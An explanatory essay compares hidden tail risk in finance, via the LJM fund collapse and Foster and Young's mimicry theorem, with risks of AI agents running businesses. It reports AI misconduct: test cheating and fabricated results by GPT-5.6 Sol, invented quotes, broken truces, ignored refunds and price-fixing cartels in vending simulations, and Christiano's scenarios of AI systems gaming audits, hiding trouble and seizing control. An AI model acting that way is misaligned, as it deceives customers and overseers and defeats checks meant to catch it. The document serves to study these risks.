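# How well hidden risk in finance predicts the risks of AI-run business

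## The comparison between hidden financial risk and AI-run business

Some investment strategies earn a steady profit for years and then lose more than they ever earned. A small chance of a very large loss is called a tail risk. The risk is hidden if it doesn't show up in the results people use to judge the strategy until the loss occurs. Several writers on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, expect something similar from AI-run economic activity, in which AI systems make most of the decisions about buying, selling, producing, investing or managing, and people judge mainly the results. These writers have in mind AI agents, which take actions towards a goal over many steps. How well hidden financial risk predicts the risks of such agents depends on whether the two share causes. A fund that failed in 2018 illustrates the causes in finance.

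### A fund that sold insurance against crashes

In January 2013 a Chicago firm, LJM Funds Management, opened a mutual fund that sold options tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Most were put options, which work much like insurance. The buyer pays a premium, and the seller must cover the buyer's loss if the index falls below an agreed level before a set date. LJM chose levels far enough below the current index that a claim was unlikely. The fund kept the premiums as profit while the market stayed calm, but in a crash it could owe many times what it had collected. It also bought options as protection, but fewer than it sold.

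For a while the results looked good. According to LJM Funds Management's *LJM Preservation and Growth Fund Prospectus* (2017), the fund's institutional shares returned 13.51% in 2016, against 11.96% for the S&P 500 with dividends. Since opening, the fund had earned 4.51% a year and lost 8.31% in its worst quarter. LJM Funds Management's *LJM Preservation & Growth Fund Passes Three-Year Anniversary* (2016) announced that Morningstar, a company that rates funds, had given the fund five stars. Morningstar gives this top rating to the top 10% of a peer group by past return adjusted for risk.

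The main source on what happened inside the firm is the *Complaint* (2021) that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed against LJM's owner, Anthony Caine, his fellow portfolio manager and their two firms. The SEC alleged that LJM told investors to expect a loss of about 20% on the worst possible day. The chief risk officer had reached that figure by doubling the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9%, and rounding up. Meanwhile, LJM's software ran stress tests every trading day to estimate how much the portfolio would lose if past crises, such as that of 2008, recurred. From late 2016, the estimated losses were above the figures given to investors on nearly every day, and on many days they approached or exceeded the funds' whole value.

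Late in 2017 markets were calm and option premiums were low. To keep returns up, the managers sold more options, with strike prices closer to the current index level. An internal report estimated how much the fund would lose if the index fell 5% and the volatility implied by option prices rose 50%. The estimated loss had averaged 17.6% of the fund until September 2017, but by 31 January 2018 it was 61.4%. Over the next few days the index fell more than 6% across two trading sessions, and the mutual fund and its sister funds lost more than $1 billion, about 80% of their value.

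The defendants settled without admitting or denying these allegations, the SEC (2025) announced. Caine and his firms agreed to repay about $4.6 million including interest, and he agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty. The SEC had alleged that he took more than $15 million out of the firms in 2017 and 2018. The mutual fund fits the pattern in which the first crash ruins the seller of insurance. But LJM had sold the strategy privately for years before 2013 and advertised how well it had done in the crash of 2008, so investors could point to a crash it had survived.

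The case has four features that together make up the pattern under test.

- **A measured reward.** Investors put in more money because of the fund's returns, and fees rose with the money. Returns stood in for what investors wanted, which was a return at a risk they could bear. A measurable quantity that people reward in place of what they want is a proxy.
- **A delayed loss.** The managers collected fees for five years before the loss arrived.
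- **A method nobody sees.** The prospectus named the strategy and warned that losses on sold options could be large. It gave no outsider a way to work out how much the fund stood to lose on a given day.
- **An evaluator who does not object.** An evaluator is whoever or whatever judges results: an auditor, a rating agency, a human reviewer or another AI model. Morningstar's stars ranked past returns, which were good. The board that oversaw the fund asked every year how LJM used its risk reports, and the SEC alleged that the managers misled it.

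In January 2018 the chief risk officer recommended closing positions and asked for authority to order cuts once risk passed a set level. Caine refused because selling would have meant booking a loss for the quarter. The last feature therefore needs a qualification, since the chief risk officer did object but had no power over the portfolio. The people whose approval kept money flowing in did not object.

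Deception increased the damage by drawing more money into the funds, but the pattern can arise without it. A manager who sold the same options and believed the 20% figure would have shown investors the same returns until February 2018.

### How AI safety writers reached a similar picture

In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), observes that trial and error works for any goal that someone can measure over a short time. A campaigner can try many ways to win a person's vote and keep the ones that work, but that person can't use trial and error to learn whether the vote would help bring about the society he or she wants. Similarly, reported crimes can fall without crime falling, and wealth on paper can grow without giving its owners more control over resources. Christiano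 argues that machine learning widens the gap between what is measured and what people want, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that research on employers and their agents gives little reason to expect this.

Society then hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue proxies. Companies maximise profit as a stand-in for value to consumers, and eventually the profit comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has affected the world. For a time, people notice these faults and fix the proxies. Later, the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people also hand this work to systems that pursue something measurable.

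The second part of the post describes AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, behave well while they are weak, and turn on people once society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. This argument depends on an assumption about the aims of AI systems, whereas an ordinary wish for higher returns is enough to explain what happened at LJM.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, noticed a gap in the first part and asked why a society that sees its proxies failing would not simply stop using them. One answer is short-term incentives. A police chief who gives up a flawed crime-prediction tool may see reported crime rise and his career suffer, whatever the long-term benefit. Caine faced much the same choice in January 2018, when reducing the risk would have hurt the quarter's results. Another answer is that people may honestly disagree about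 whether anything is wrong, since most of them really are better off for a while.

Both cases involve a proxy and a complacent evaluator, but the losses differ. LJM's investors took their losses over two trading days and could see them on a statement. In his 2019 post, Christiano expected a gradual decline, perhaps with no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Two years later, Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) came much closer to a financial story. ("Outer" alignment is the task of giving a system the right objective.) In it, AI systems come to run factories, warehouses and construction, and to invest money based on audits by other AI systems. At first people can follow what is happening. Then the factory designs and investment arguments grow too complicated, and people start to judge "by results": Amazon pays its shareholders, consumers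 like the products, and the account balance goes up.

Early in Christiano's story, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and the client discovers this only on trying to withdraw. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite earning no revenue. People correct both faults. When a fraud comes to light, the adviser receives a large negative reward in training. When someone revises an audit, the factory's score changes to match, with an added penalty. The systems learn that good early figures count for little if anything will look suspicious next year. People go on to audit the auditors, install more cameras and train AI systems to predict what every sensor will show.

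These repairs resemble taking back a bonus or restating accounts in finance. Both work only on faults that somebody eventually discovers. The Ponzi scheme was discovered when the client asked for the money, but a seller of crash insurance had no loss to restate before February 2018.

The failure at the end of Christiano's story has a different source. By then AI systems have built and maintain the sensors, communications and systems of accountability, which all serve to ensure that nobody ever reports trouble. People can no longer tell a well-founded warning from a bogus one, and human investigators who take a factory apart cannot understand the machinery inside. Finally, AI systems insert weaknesses into sensors, seize data centres and stop the people who try to intervene, while every report stays perfect. In finance, a hidden loss normally ends with somebody not receiving money. That does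 not happen in Christiano's story, so it is more frightening than LJM but a less exact parallel.

The story is also a thought experiment. Christiano said the outcome was worse than he expected, and placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of three counts: how hard alignment is, how competently society responds, and how badly things end. He thought a messier world was also likely, in which AI systems commit fraud openly and much earlier. The story shows that a sequence of events is coherent, but it isn't evidence of how often AI systems behave this way.

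Jan Kulveit and colleagues restated the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human labour and judgement, without any AI system seizing power. Legal scholars have borrowed from finance more directly. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh adopted the financial concept of systemic risk, the danger that a whole system breaks down instead of one part. They also warned that the comparison has limits, because financial markets operate within fairly well-defined rules on capital, while AI systems are more opaque and feed back into one another in ways that such rules can miss.

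### How much AI agents run in late 2026

By the end of 2026 many firms used AI agents, but far fewer let them make important decisions. EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government for *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings*, published on 3 December 2026. It found that 83% of their organisations used agents for low-risk internal tasks such as searching for information. Only 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts.

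Other surveys from November gave very different answers. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a poll of 3,600 decision-makers in which over half said their AI could act on its own. PYMNTS found that 89% of large American companies used AI agents, but only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. The lowest figure was 10%, the share of companies that let agents decide without a human, according to the headline of a Russian trade-press article, Sostav.ru's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026). Much of the spread probably comes from the wording of the questions. The figures also don't measure how much work agents do, since a firm where one agent renews software licences counts the same as a firm that agents largely run.

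Shopping data show the difference between help and delegation more clearly. Americans spent a record $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday, 30 November, and visits to shopping sites from AI tools rose 91% from a year earlier, according to Adobe figures in CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* (2026). Adobe counts clicks on links, which do not show whether AI handled the purchase, as etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) noted. Salesforce, a business software company, had forecast that AI would influence 21% of the week's online sales worldwide, IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reported. Yet a Salesforce analyst said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* that only about 8% of shoppers had ever let an AI agent buy something for them.

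Consultancies, software vendors and the trade press produced all of these numbers, and some of these sources sell AI agents. A cautious reading is that most of the activity was AI-assisted and only a minority was AI-run in the strict sense. There is little track record for estimating rare losses. EY found that 99% of organisations had seen a problem or near miss with an agent in the past year, but its survey did not measure severity and could only count problems that someone had noticed.

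### An invented purchasing agent

The real record is short, so this example is made up. Suppose a manufacturer puts an AI agent in charge of purchasing and judges it by the quarterly purchasing bill. The manufacturer is the deployer, the person or firm that puts an agent to work and receives its results. The agent finds that backup suppliers cost more than the main ones, so it stops ordering from the backups and cuts the bill by 4%.

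Without backups, a fire or a bankruptcy at a main supplier can stop production. Let the chance of a stoppage be 2% in each quarter, independent of earlier quarters, and let a stoppage cost 300% of a quarter's bill. Taking the bill before the change as 100, the average result per quarter is:

saving − (chance of stoppage × cost of stoppage) = 4 − (0.02 × 300) = 4 − 6 = −2

The policy loses 2% of the bill a quarter on average, although 98 quarters in 100 show a gain of 4%. One stoppage wipes out the savings of 75 quarters, or almost 19 years. The chance of going three years without one is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or about 78%. Most firms that adopted the policy would therefore have a clean record after three years, meaning that the rare loss had not yet occurred. Such a record does little to distinguish this agent from one that found real savings, as finance theorists have proved in a general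 form.

This example has all four features of LJM's case. The bill is the proxy, the stoppage is the delayed loss, the choice of suppliers is hard to spot among thousands of orders, and the evaluator is a finance director who compares this quarter's bill with the last one. None of this requires the agent to hide the risk, or even to know that it is taking one.

They are present, however, because the example was built that way. The harder test is whether, for each mechanism, the AI case shares the cause that produced the financial result or only resembles it. For example, Caine's pay rose with the money in his funds, so he gained from extra risk as long as the market stayed calm. A purchasing agent isn't paid. If LJM's result depended on a person getting rich before the crash, the AI case only resembles it. But if it is enough that somebody keeps and extends whatever scores well, then a firm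 that gives its cheapest purchasing agent more to buy has reproduced the cause, even though the agent receives no bonus.

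## Paying for measured results rewards hidden risk as well as skill

A firm that gives more work to whichever purchasing agent has the best figures relies on those figures to separate real savings from hidden risk. Investors rely on a fund's returns in the same way, and Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, worked out how far they can safely do so. They studied hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds whose managers typically take 1% to 2% of the money each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. Many of these funds publish audited gains and losses but not their holdings. Foster and Young proved that a manager with no skill can match a skilled manager's record for years without knowing how the skilled manager achieves it, and they calculated the odds of this happening.

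### Copying a record without the skill

Take a fund whose benchmark is a safe government bond. Let x1 be the factor by which the manager multiplies the fund in the first year beyond what the bond would have earned, so that x1 = 1.10 means an excess return of 10%. Let x2, x3 and so on up to xT stand for the later years. A manager is unskilled if none of the strategies open to them has an average factor above 1. According to the theorem, for any sequence of factors that are each at least 1, an unskilled manager has a strategy that reproduces the whole sequence with a probability of at least:

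1 / (x1 × x2 × ... × xT)

The proof for a single year uses a simplified version of the options that LJM sold. Each option pays $1 if a share index is below an agreed level on an agreed day, and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose the unskilled manager has $100 million and wants to show an excess return of 10%. (The arithmetic leaves out interest over the option's short life.)

1. The manager picks an index level at which the market price of one option is 1 − 1/1.10 dollars, or about 9.1 cents.
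2. The manager sells 110 million options and collects $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer.
3. If the index stays above the level, the options expire and the fund keeps its $110 million, an excess return of 10%. The manager leaves the money in the safe bond for the rest of the year.
4. If the index falls below the level, the fund pays out $110 million and has nothing left.

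The price of an option that pays $1 would equal the chance of a payout if shares rose no faster than the bond on average. In Foster and Young's model, shares do rise faster, so a payout is less likely than the price implies. The chance of ruin is therefore at most 9.1%, and the fund survives the year with a probability of at least 1/1.10, or about 91%. The same calculation works for any other target, and the probability of surviving several years is the product of the yearly survival probabilities.

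If a skilled manager beats the bond by 10% every year for ten years, the mimic can match that record with a probability of at least 1/1.1^10, or about 39%. If 1,000 unskilled managers each placed separate bets of this kind, at least about 386 would be expected to have the same record after ten years. At the least favourable odds the theorem allows, the 1,000 funds together would have earned only what the bond paid, because the losses of the ruined funds would cancel the gains of the survivors.

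Until the crash, the two managers have identical returns, so any contract based on returns alone pays them identical fees. They also attract new money at the same rate, because new investors see the same record. Foster and Young also allowed for the chance of a crash and found that, for each dollar of return delivered on average, the mimic still collects at least as much in fees as the skilled manager. For a $100 million fund and a bond paying 5%, they put the mimic's expected fees over ten years at somewhat more than $40 million, roughly half what the skilled manager would collect.

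Some familiar safeguards do little to help. Many contracts have a high-water mark, so the manager earns a bonus only when the fund is worth more than ever before. But a mimic's fund reaches a new high every year until it collapses. Requiring managers to put their own money in the fund doesn't separate mimics from skilled managers either, because the mimic's stake loses nothing on average. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) found that the problem remains substantial even with postponed pay, clawbacks or penalties. In 2007, they had suggested that skilled managers reveal more about their strategies and risks.

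The theorem applies to honest managers as well as dishonest ones. Foster and Young pointed out that investors end up in much the same position whether their manager is a con artist or sincerely believes in a lucky strategy. The theorem doesn't show how many managers behave like this. Foster and Young cite research in which many share-based hedge funds had payoffs like those of a seller of crash insurance, but add that this doesn't prove the managers chose such payoffs knowingly.

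### Agents with equal records get equal rewards

The step about contracts applies unchanged to AI. In reinforcement learning, a training method, an AI system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. If the reward depends only on the record, two policies (ways of choosing actions) with the same record get the same reward. Likewise, a firm that compares trained agents by their quarterly figures will rate two agents with the same figures equally.

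The invented purchasing agent, with its 2% risk of a stoppage each quarter, had about a 78% chance of a clean record after three years. Suppose its employer initially thinks it equally likely that the agent has found real savings or has dropped the backups. An agent with real savings and no added risk would certainly have a clean record. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this is the risky agent, given three clean years, is:

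0.78 / (1 + 0.78) ≈ 44%

Three years of good results have lowered the employer's estimate from 50% to 44%. Getting it down to 5% on results alone would take about 146 clean quarters, or more than 36 years.

A developer can reduce hidden risk during training in ways an investor can't. It can run thousands of simulated quarters, and in 10,000 of them a 2% risk would produce about 200 stoppages. Dropping the backups would then lower the average reward, so training would steer the agent away from it. A developer can also make the penalty for a stoppage as large as it likes, whereas fund managers can't pay back more than they own. This may be part of why Foster and Young could say in 2010 that some measures of performance, unlike pay contracts, can't be manipulated.

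But a simulation can reveal the risk only if it includes the fires and bankruptcies that cause stoppages. If its designers left them out, a million simulated quarters would show a steady 4% saving and no losses. A gap in the simulation can therefore hide an AI agent's risk however long the record is, whereas an investor misses the risk because the record is short. Once the agent is at work, its employer has only one real history to judge it by, so the 44% calculation applies again.

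### Which jobs offer this trade

The theorem depends on a market in which anyone can accept the risk of a rare, large loss in return for a small, steady gain, in any amount. Most jobs have no such market. An agent that translates leaflets or sorts invoices does many small tasks, and a mistake in one usually costs little. Trades resembling option sales are easier to find where a firm pays for protection that it seldom needs. An agent could cancel insurance, run down spare stock, postpone maintenance or lend to weaker borrowers at higher rates. Each choice improves the next few quarters' figures, and the firm loses money only if something goes wrong.

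These trades are more limited than options. The purchasing agent can drop its backup suppliers only once. After that, the lower bill becomes normal, and the agent must find something else to cut to show another improvement. So unlike Foster and Young's mimic, it can't copy whatever record it likes.

A business can take hidden risk on worse terms than the mimic does. The mimic's investors lose nothing on average before fees, because the market price of an option compensates the seller for the average payout. Nobody quotes a price for the risk of having no backup supplier. A saving of 4% would fairly compensate for a 1.33% chance of a 300% loss, but the purchasing agent accepted a 2% chance, and the purchasing bill would not show the mistake.

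A result in optimisation theory suggests why this sort of protection is likely to be cut first. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, describes a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which several valuable features compete for limited resources and a proxy counts only some of them. Maximising the proxy eventually drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on those features could raise the proxy instead. A purchasing bill leaves out the ability to withstand a fire, so in this model the agent keeps cutting that ability until none is left.

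Neth doesn't think maximising a proxy is always harmful. In one of his examples, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. If you start with 3 units of each, maximising the proxy leaves about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If you start with 2 units of each, total value rises from 4 to about 4.25. Whether maximising the proxy does harm therefore depends on how much value there was at the start. The basic model includes neither uncertainty nor a timetable, so applying it to rare losses means extending it.

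The other assumption is that the manager wants fees. An agent receives none, but selection can have the same effect even if no agent wants anything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a manufacturer tries 20 purchasing agents in 20 plants for three years. Sixteen change nothing, two negotiate real savings of 3%, and two save 4% by dropping backup suppliers. If each plant without backups has a 22% chance of a stoppage over the three years, and stoppages at different plants are independent, the chance that at least one of the two avoids a stoppage is 1 − 0.22², or about 95%. In that case an agent that dropped its backups has the best record, and the manufacturer copies it to the other plants.

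In finance, fees give a manager a reason to look for hidden risk, while selection can only keep what some agent happened to try. If no agent had dropped its suppliers, the manufacturer would have picked one with real savings. A capable model might narrow this difference if it works out which costs its evaluator never counts. But Foster and Young note that a cautious manager, or one who wants a long career, may refuse to gamble. Selection on short records doesn't teach a model this caution, although it may have learned some elsewhere in its training.

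### Rare errors in the reward

Another theorem seems to address the same problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines a safeguard used in training chatbots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use the predictions to reward the first. Because the predictions contain errors that the first model could exploit, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour.

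The penalty uses a quantity called KL divergence. If P gives the new probabilities of each possible answer and Q gives the original ones, then:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all answers of P(answer) × log(P(answer) / Q(answer))

It is zero when nothing has changed and rises sharply when the model often gives answers it would almost never have given before.

The reward for an answer is U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the error. The result of training depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. If the model learns to give an answer with an extra million points of error once in every million answers, its average reward rises by about 1, while almost all its answers stay the same. When errors are heavy-tailed, the original model already gave such answers often enough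 that the penalty for departing from it is small. By choosing rarer and larger errors, the model can raise its average reward by any amount while the penalty shrinks towards zero and its answers are no better on average than before training.

If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that large errors quickly become less likely as their size grows, and are unrelated to the true value, then loosening the penalty lets the true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues cautioned that in practice the errors do seem to be related to the true value.

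Kwa and colleagues also measured two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random text, and used Starling alone to score 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also used a search program to look for text that Starling would greatly overrate. If 1% of answers had used the best string it found, the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, and the KL divergence would have been very large. The heavy-tailed failure was possible in theory but didn't appear in these models, which are small by 2026 standards. The researchers warned that later sources of reward might differ, since heavy tails are common in the real world. Capping the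 reward would prevent this particular failure.

Catastrophic Goodhart is nearly the reverse of hidden tail risk. Its rare event is a huge reward that corresponds to nothing real, whereas LJM's was a huge real loss that had been missing from the returns. The error in the purchasing agent's reward is never extreme in a normal quarter. The bill shows a gain of 4 when the true average is a loss of 2, so the reward is too high by only 6 points each time. A reward model could therefore pass every test for heavy tails and still reward the agent for dropping its suppliers.

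### Models that cheat on tests

There is now good evidence of ordinary reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used software tasks to try to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

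The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR said it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

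OpenAI itself reported similar behaviour. R&D World quotes its system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

These findings show that a strong model may pursue the score at the expense of the task, but not that it would accept a small chance of a large loss. A stolen answer is already worthless as evidence of ability when the model submits it, and an evaluator who reads the logs can find it the same day. An evaluator who saw every order the purchasing agent placed would still need to estimate the chance of a fire.

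METR has raised a similar concern about clean records in future models. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the misconduct, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If developers train away only the cheating they find, models that stop cheating and models that start hiding it would both have cleaner records.

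### Businesses judged by the money they make

Simulated businesses should be a better place to look, since they last long enough for a bad decision to cause trouble later. The best known began with Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a model runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. The score was the business's final net worth, with unsold stock valued at what the model had paid for it. Results varied widely between runs, and even the top models sometimes sold nothing.

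Other researchers have since built simulations of online shops, a supermarket and a start-up company. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) says that simulations of this kind judge an agent by its accumulated balance, and *AutoVend* (2026) says that tests of running a shop mainly use the accumulated economic outcome. So these simulations judge an agent mainly by its financial results, just as investors can judge a fund by its returns.

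In Vending-Bench 2, each model starts with $500 and runs its business for a simulated year. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, which runs the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came well ahead of its rivals, and TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached an average of $11,182 by July 2026.

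Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Arena, where several models operate vending machines in the same place and can email and trade with one another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers there and broke 11 truces with competitors. Across six runs it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. In one run it reasoned in writing that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. Models could report misconduct to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and no action followed.

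Ignoring refunds could be a hidden risk for a real shop, which might do well for months before facing a lawsuit or losing its payment provider. The reported set-up gives no sign that anything comparable could happen in the simulation. If no such rare loss was possible, the model took no tail risk and instead found a cost that the scoring did not count.

Price-fixing raises the same difficulty. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". A real cartel earns steady extra profit at a small risk of prosecution, so price-fixing is probably the closest of these behaviours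 to selling crash insurance. But here too, Andon Labs does not mention a prosecutor in the simulations.

Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculated, while cautioning against reading too much into the idea, that the model's limits may depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it does. If so, this would matter a great deal for hidden risk, because a record leaves out harm that no one can detect. Testing the explanation would require experiments that vary harm and detectability separately.

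The models that cheated often didn't earn the most. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, and it earned less than the older Opus 4.7 when running a business alone. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds over the same six runs as Opus 5 and still won, with a final balance that TechFeed put at about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), however, found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. These results don't show how much the misconduct itself was worth, because there were so few runs and the models differ in many ways besides honesty. This weakens any claim that the models behaved badly because doing so scored well.

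### Real shops and their short records

Real businesses have tail risks, whether or not anyone designed them in. The first well-documented trial, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money visibly, giving discounts to nearly everyone who asked and selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. These losses soon showed in the balance, unlike hidden risk, which leaves a clean record until disaster strikes.

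For the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent running the snack shop better tools and a second AI agent as its chief executive, partly to put more pressure on it to perform. The Decoder reported that, with newer models and more locations, the business became profitable and weeks of negative margins largely disappeared. There is no particular reason to suspect hidden risk in a snack shop, but the profits alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better decisions and how much, if any, came from risks that had not yet gone wrong.

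Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines for which AI agents made all the business decisions. By June 2026 the company also had a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told the magazine that the original vending machine was now doing so well that he didn't think humans could do much better. The article gave no profit figures. Distill Intelligence, a site that summarises company news, puts sales by Mona, one of Andon's agents, at 44,000 Swedish kronor, but sales figures reflect neither costs nor risks.

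An episode in Lichtenberg's article shows how a good outcome can hide a poor method. An Andon agent had to buy supplies for a conference while about 25 journalists sent it requests. It lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before. The goods arrived just in time. Someone who checked only whether they arrived would have recorded a success, although one late delivery could have ruined it. But the cause seems to have been too many requests at once, not a reward for leaving little margin.

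Other trials suggest that many agents are still too unreliable for risk hidden by a long clean record to be the main worry. Futurism reports that an AI-run kiosk at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A newsletter, Build Fast with AI (2026), describes a test in which seven models each received $300, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything. The newsletter is a weak source for a single short test, and the time limit may explain the result as much as the models' abilities do.

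### The missing experiment

None of these trials shows an agent taking on tail risk because doing so scored well, and there seems to be no published study that does. The closest research uses simulated financial markets. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarises work by Dou and colleagues on trading programs that learn by reinforcement. In some market conditions the programs failed to coordinate, which kept prices stable, but in others they learned to ride bubbles together by buying overpriced assets, which made prices less stable. A later study by Dou gave the programs the ability to plan ahead. When many other traders were chasing price rises, the programs learned to create bubbles and then exploit them.

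Someone who rides a bubble earns steady gains but risks a sudden loss, much as LJM did. But a trader who sells in time makes a real profit, and it's unclear from the summary whether the programs lost more in crashes than they had earned beforehand. Such losses would count as hidden tail risk only if they were also missing from the results used to train the programs.

A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could give a simulated business a 2% chance of fire each quarter and offer the agent running it insurance at a price that makes it worth buying on average. They could then train one group of agents on four-quarter records and another on 100-quarter records, keeping the total number of quarters the same and scoring each record only by its rank against the others. A fire would appear in about 8% of the short records and 87% of the long ones. If the first group learned to cancel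 its insurance and the second kept it, selection on short records would have produced hidden tail risk without anyone earning a fee. Training a third group in a simulation without fires would show how much of the danger comes from what the simulation's designers left out.

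## Losses that arrive after the reward has been given

A fire that strikes once in 50 quarters will usually miss a four-quarter training record because it is rare. Other losses are common but slow. Inderst, Hoffmann and Opp, in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, model a bank employee who wins business now and whose diligence affects how many loans default later. With invented numbers, the problem unfolds like this:

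1. In March, a loan officer lends $100,000 to each of 100 businesses. The bank earns a fee of $2,000 per loan, or $200,000 in all. (Assume that interest only covers the bank's other costs.)
2. In December, the bank pays the officer a bonus based on the year's fees.
3. In the third year, five borrowers default. The bank loses $60,000 on each, or $300,000 in all.
4. By then the officer has spent the bonus, and the bank has taught its new recruits to lend the same way.

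The loans lost $100,000 overall, but the bonus treated them as a gain of $200,000. A human loan officer may still hear about the defaults and become more careful. An AI system in training learns only from the rewards that reach it. Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in episodes, which are runs with a definite end, and adjusts the system to raise a total such as:

r0 + γ × r1 + γ² × r2 + ... + γ^T × rT

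Here r0 is the reward now, rT is the reward at the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 per quarter, a loss 12 quarters ahead counts for 28% of its size. A loss after the last step isn't counted at all, so an AI loan officer trained on an episode that ended with the December bonus would learn to make the same 100 loans again.

The bank can find out how risky its loans are by waiting three years, since five defaults in 100 loans are hard to miss. Waiting helps the purchasing agent's employer much less, because with a 2% risk, a stoppage might happen next quarter or not for decades.

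### How long a clean record must be

Suppose the employer wants 95% confidence that its agent has not created a 2% chance of a stoppage each quarter. It needs a clean record so long that an agent with this risk would produce one less than 5% of the time. The chance of n clean quarters in a row is 0.98^n, which gives:

- 0.98^148 ≈ 0.0503
- 0.98^149 ≈ 0.0493

So the employer needs 149 clean quarters, or about 37 years. The earlier figure of 146 quarters was for a slightly different question, which assumed an even chance at the start that the agent was risky. For small risks, dividing 3 by the risk per quarter gives roughly the number of clean quarters needed. A risk of 0.1% per quarter would take about 3,000 quarters, or 750 years, to rule out.

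It takes 224 clean quarters, or 56 years, to rule out every risk above the break-even level of 1.33%, so even 149 clean quarters wouldn't prove that the savings were worth having.

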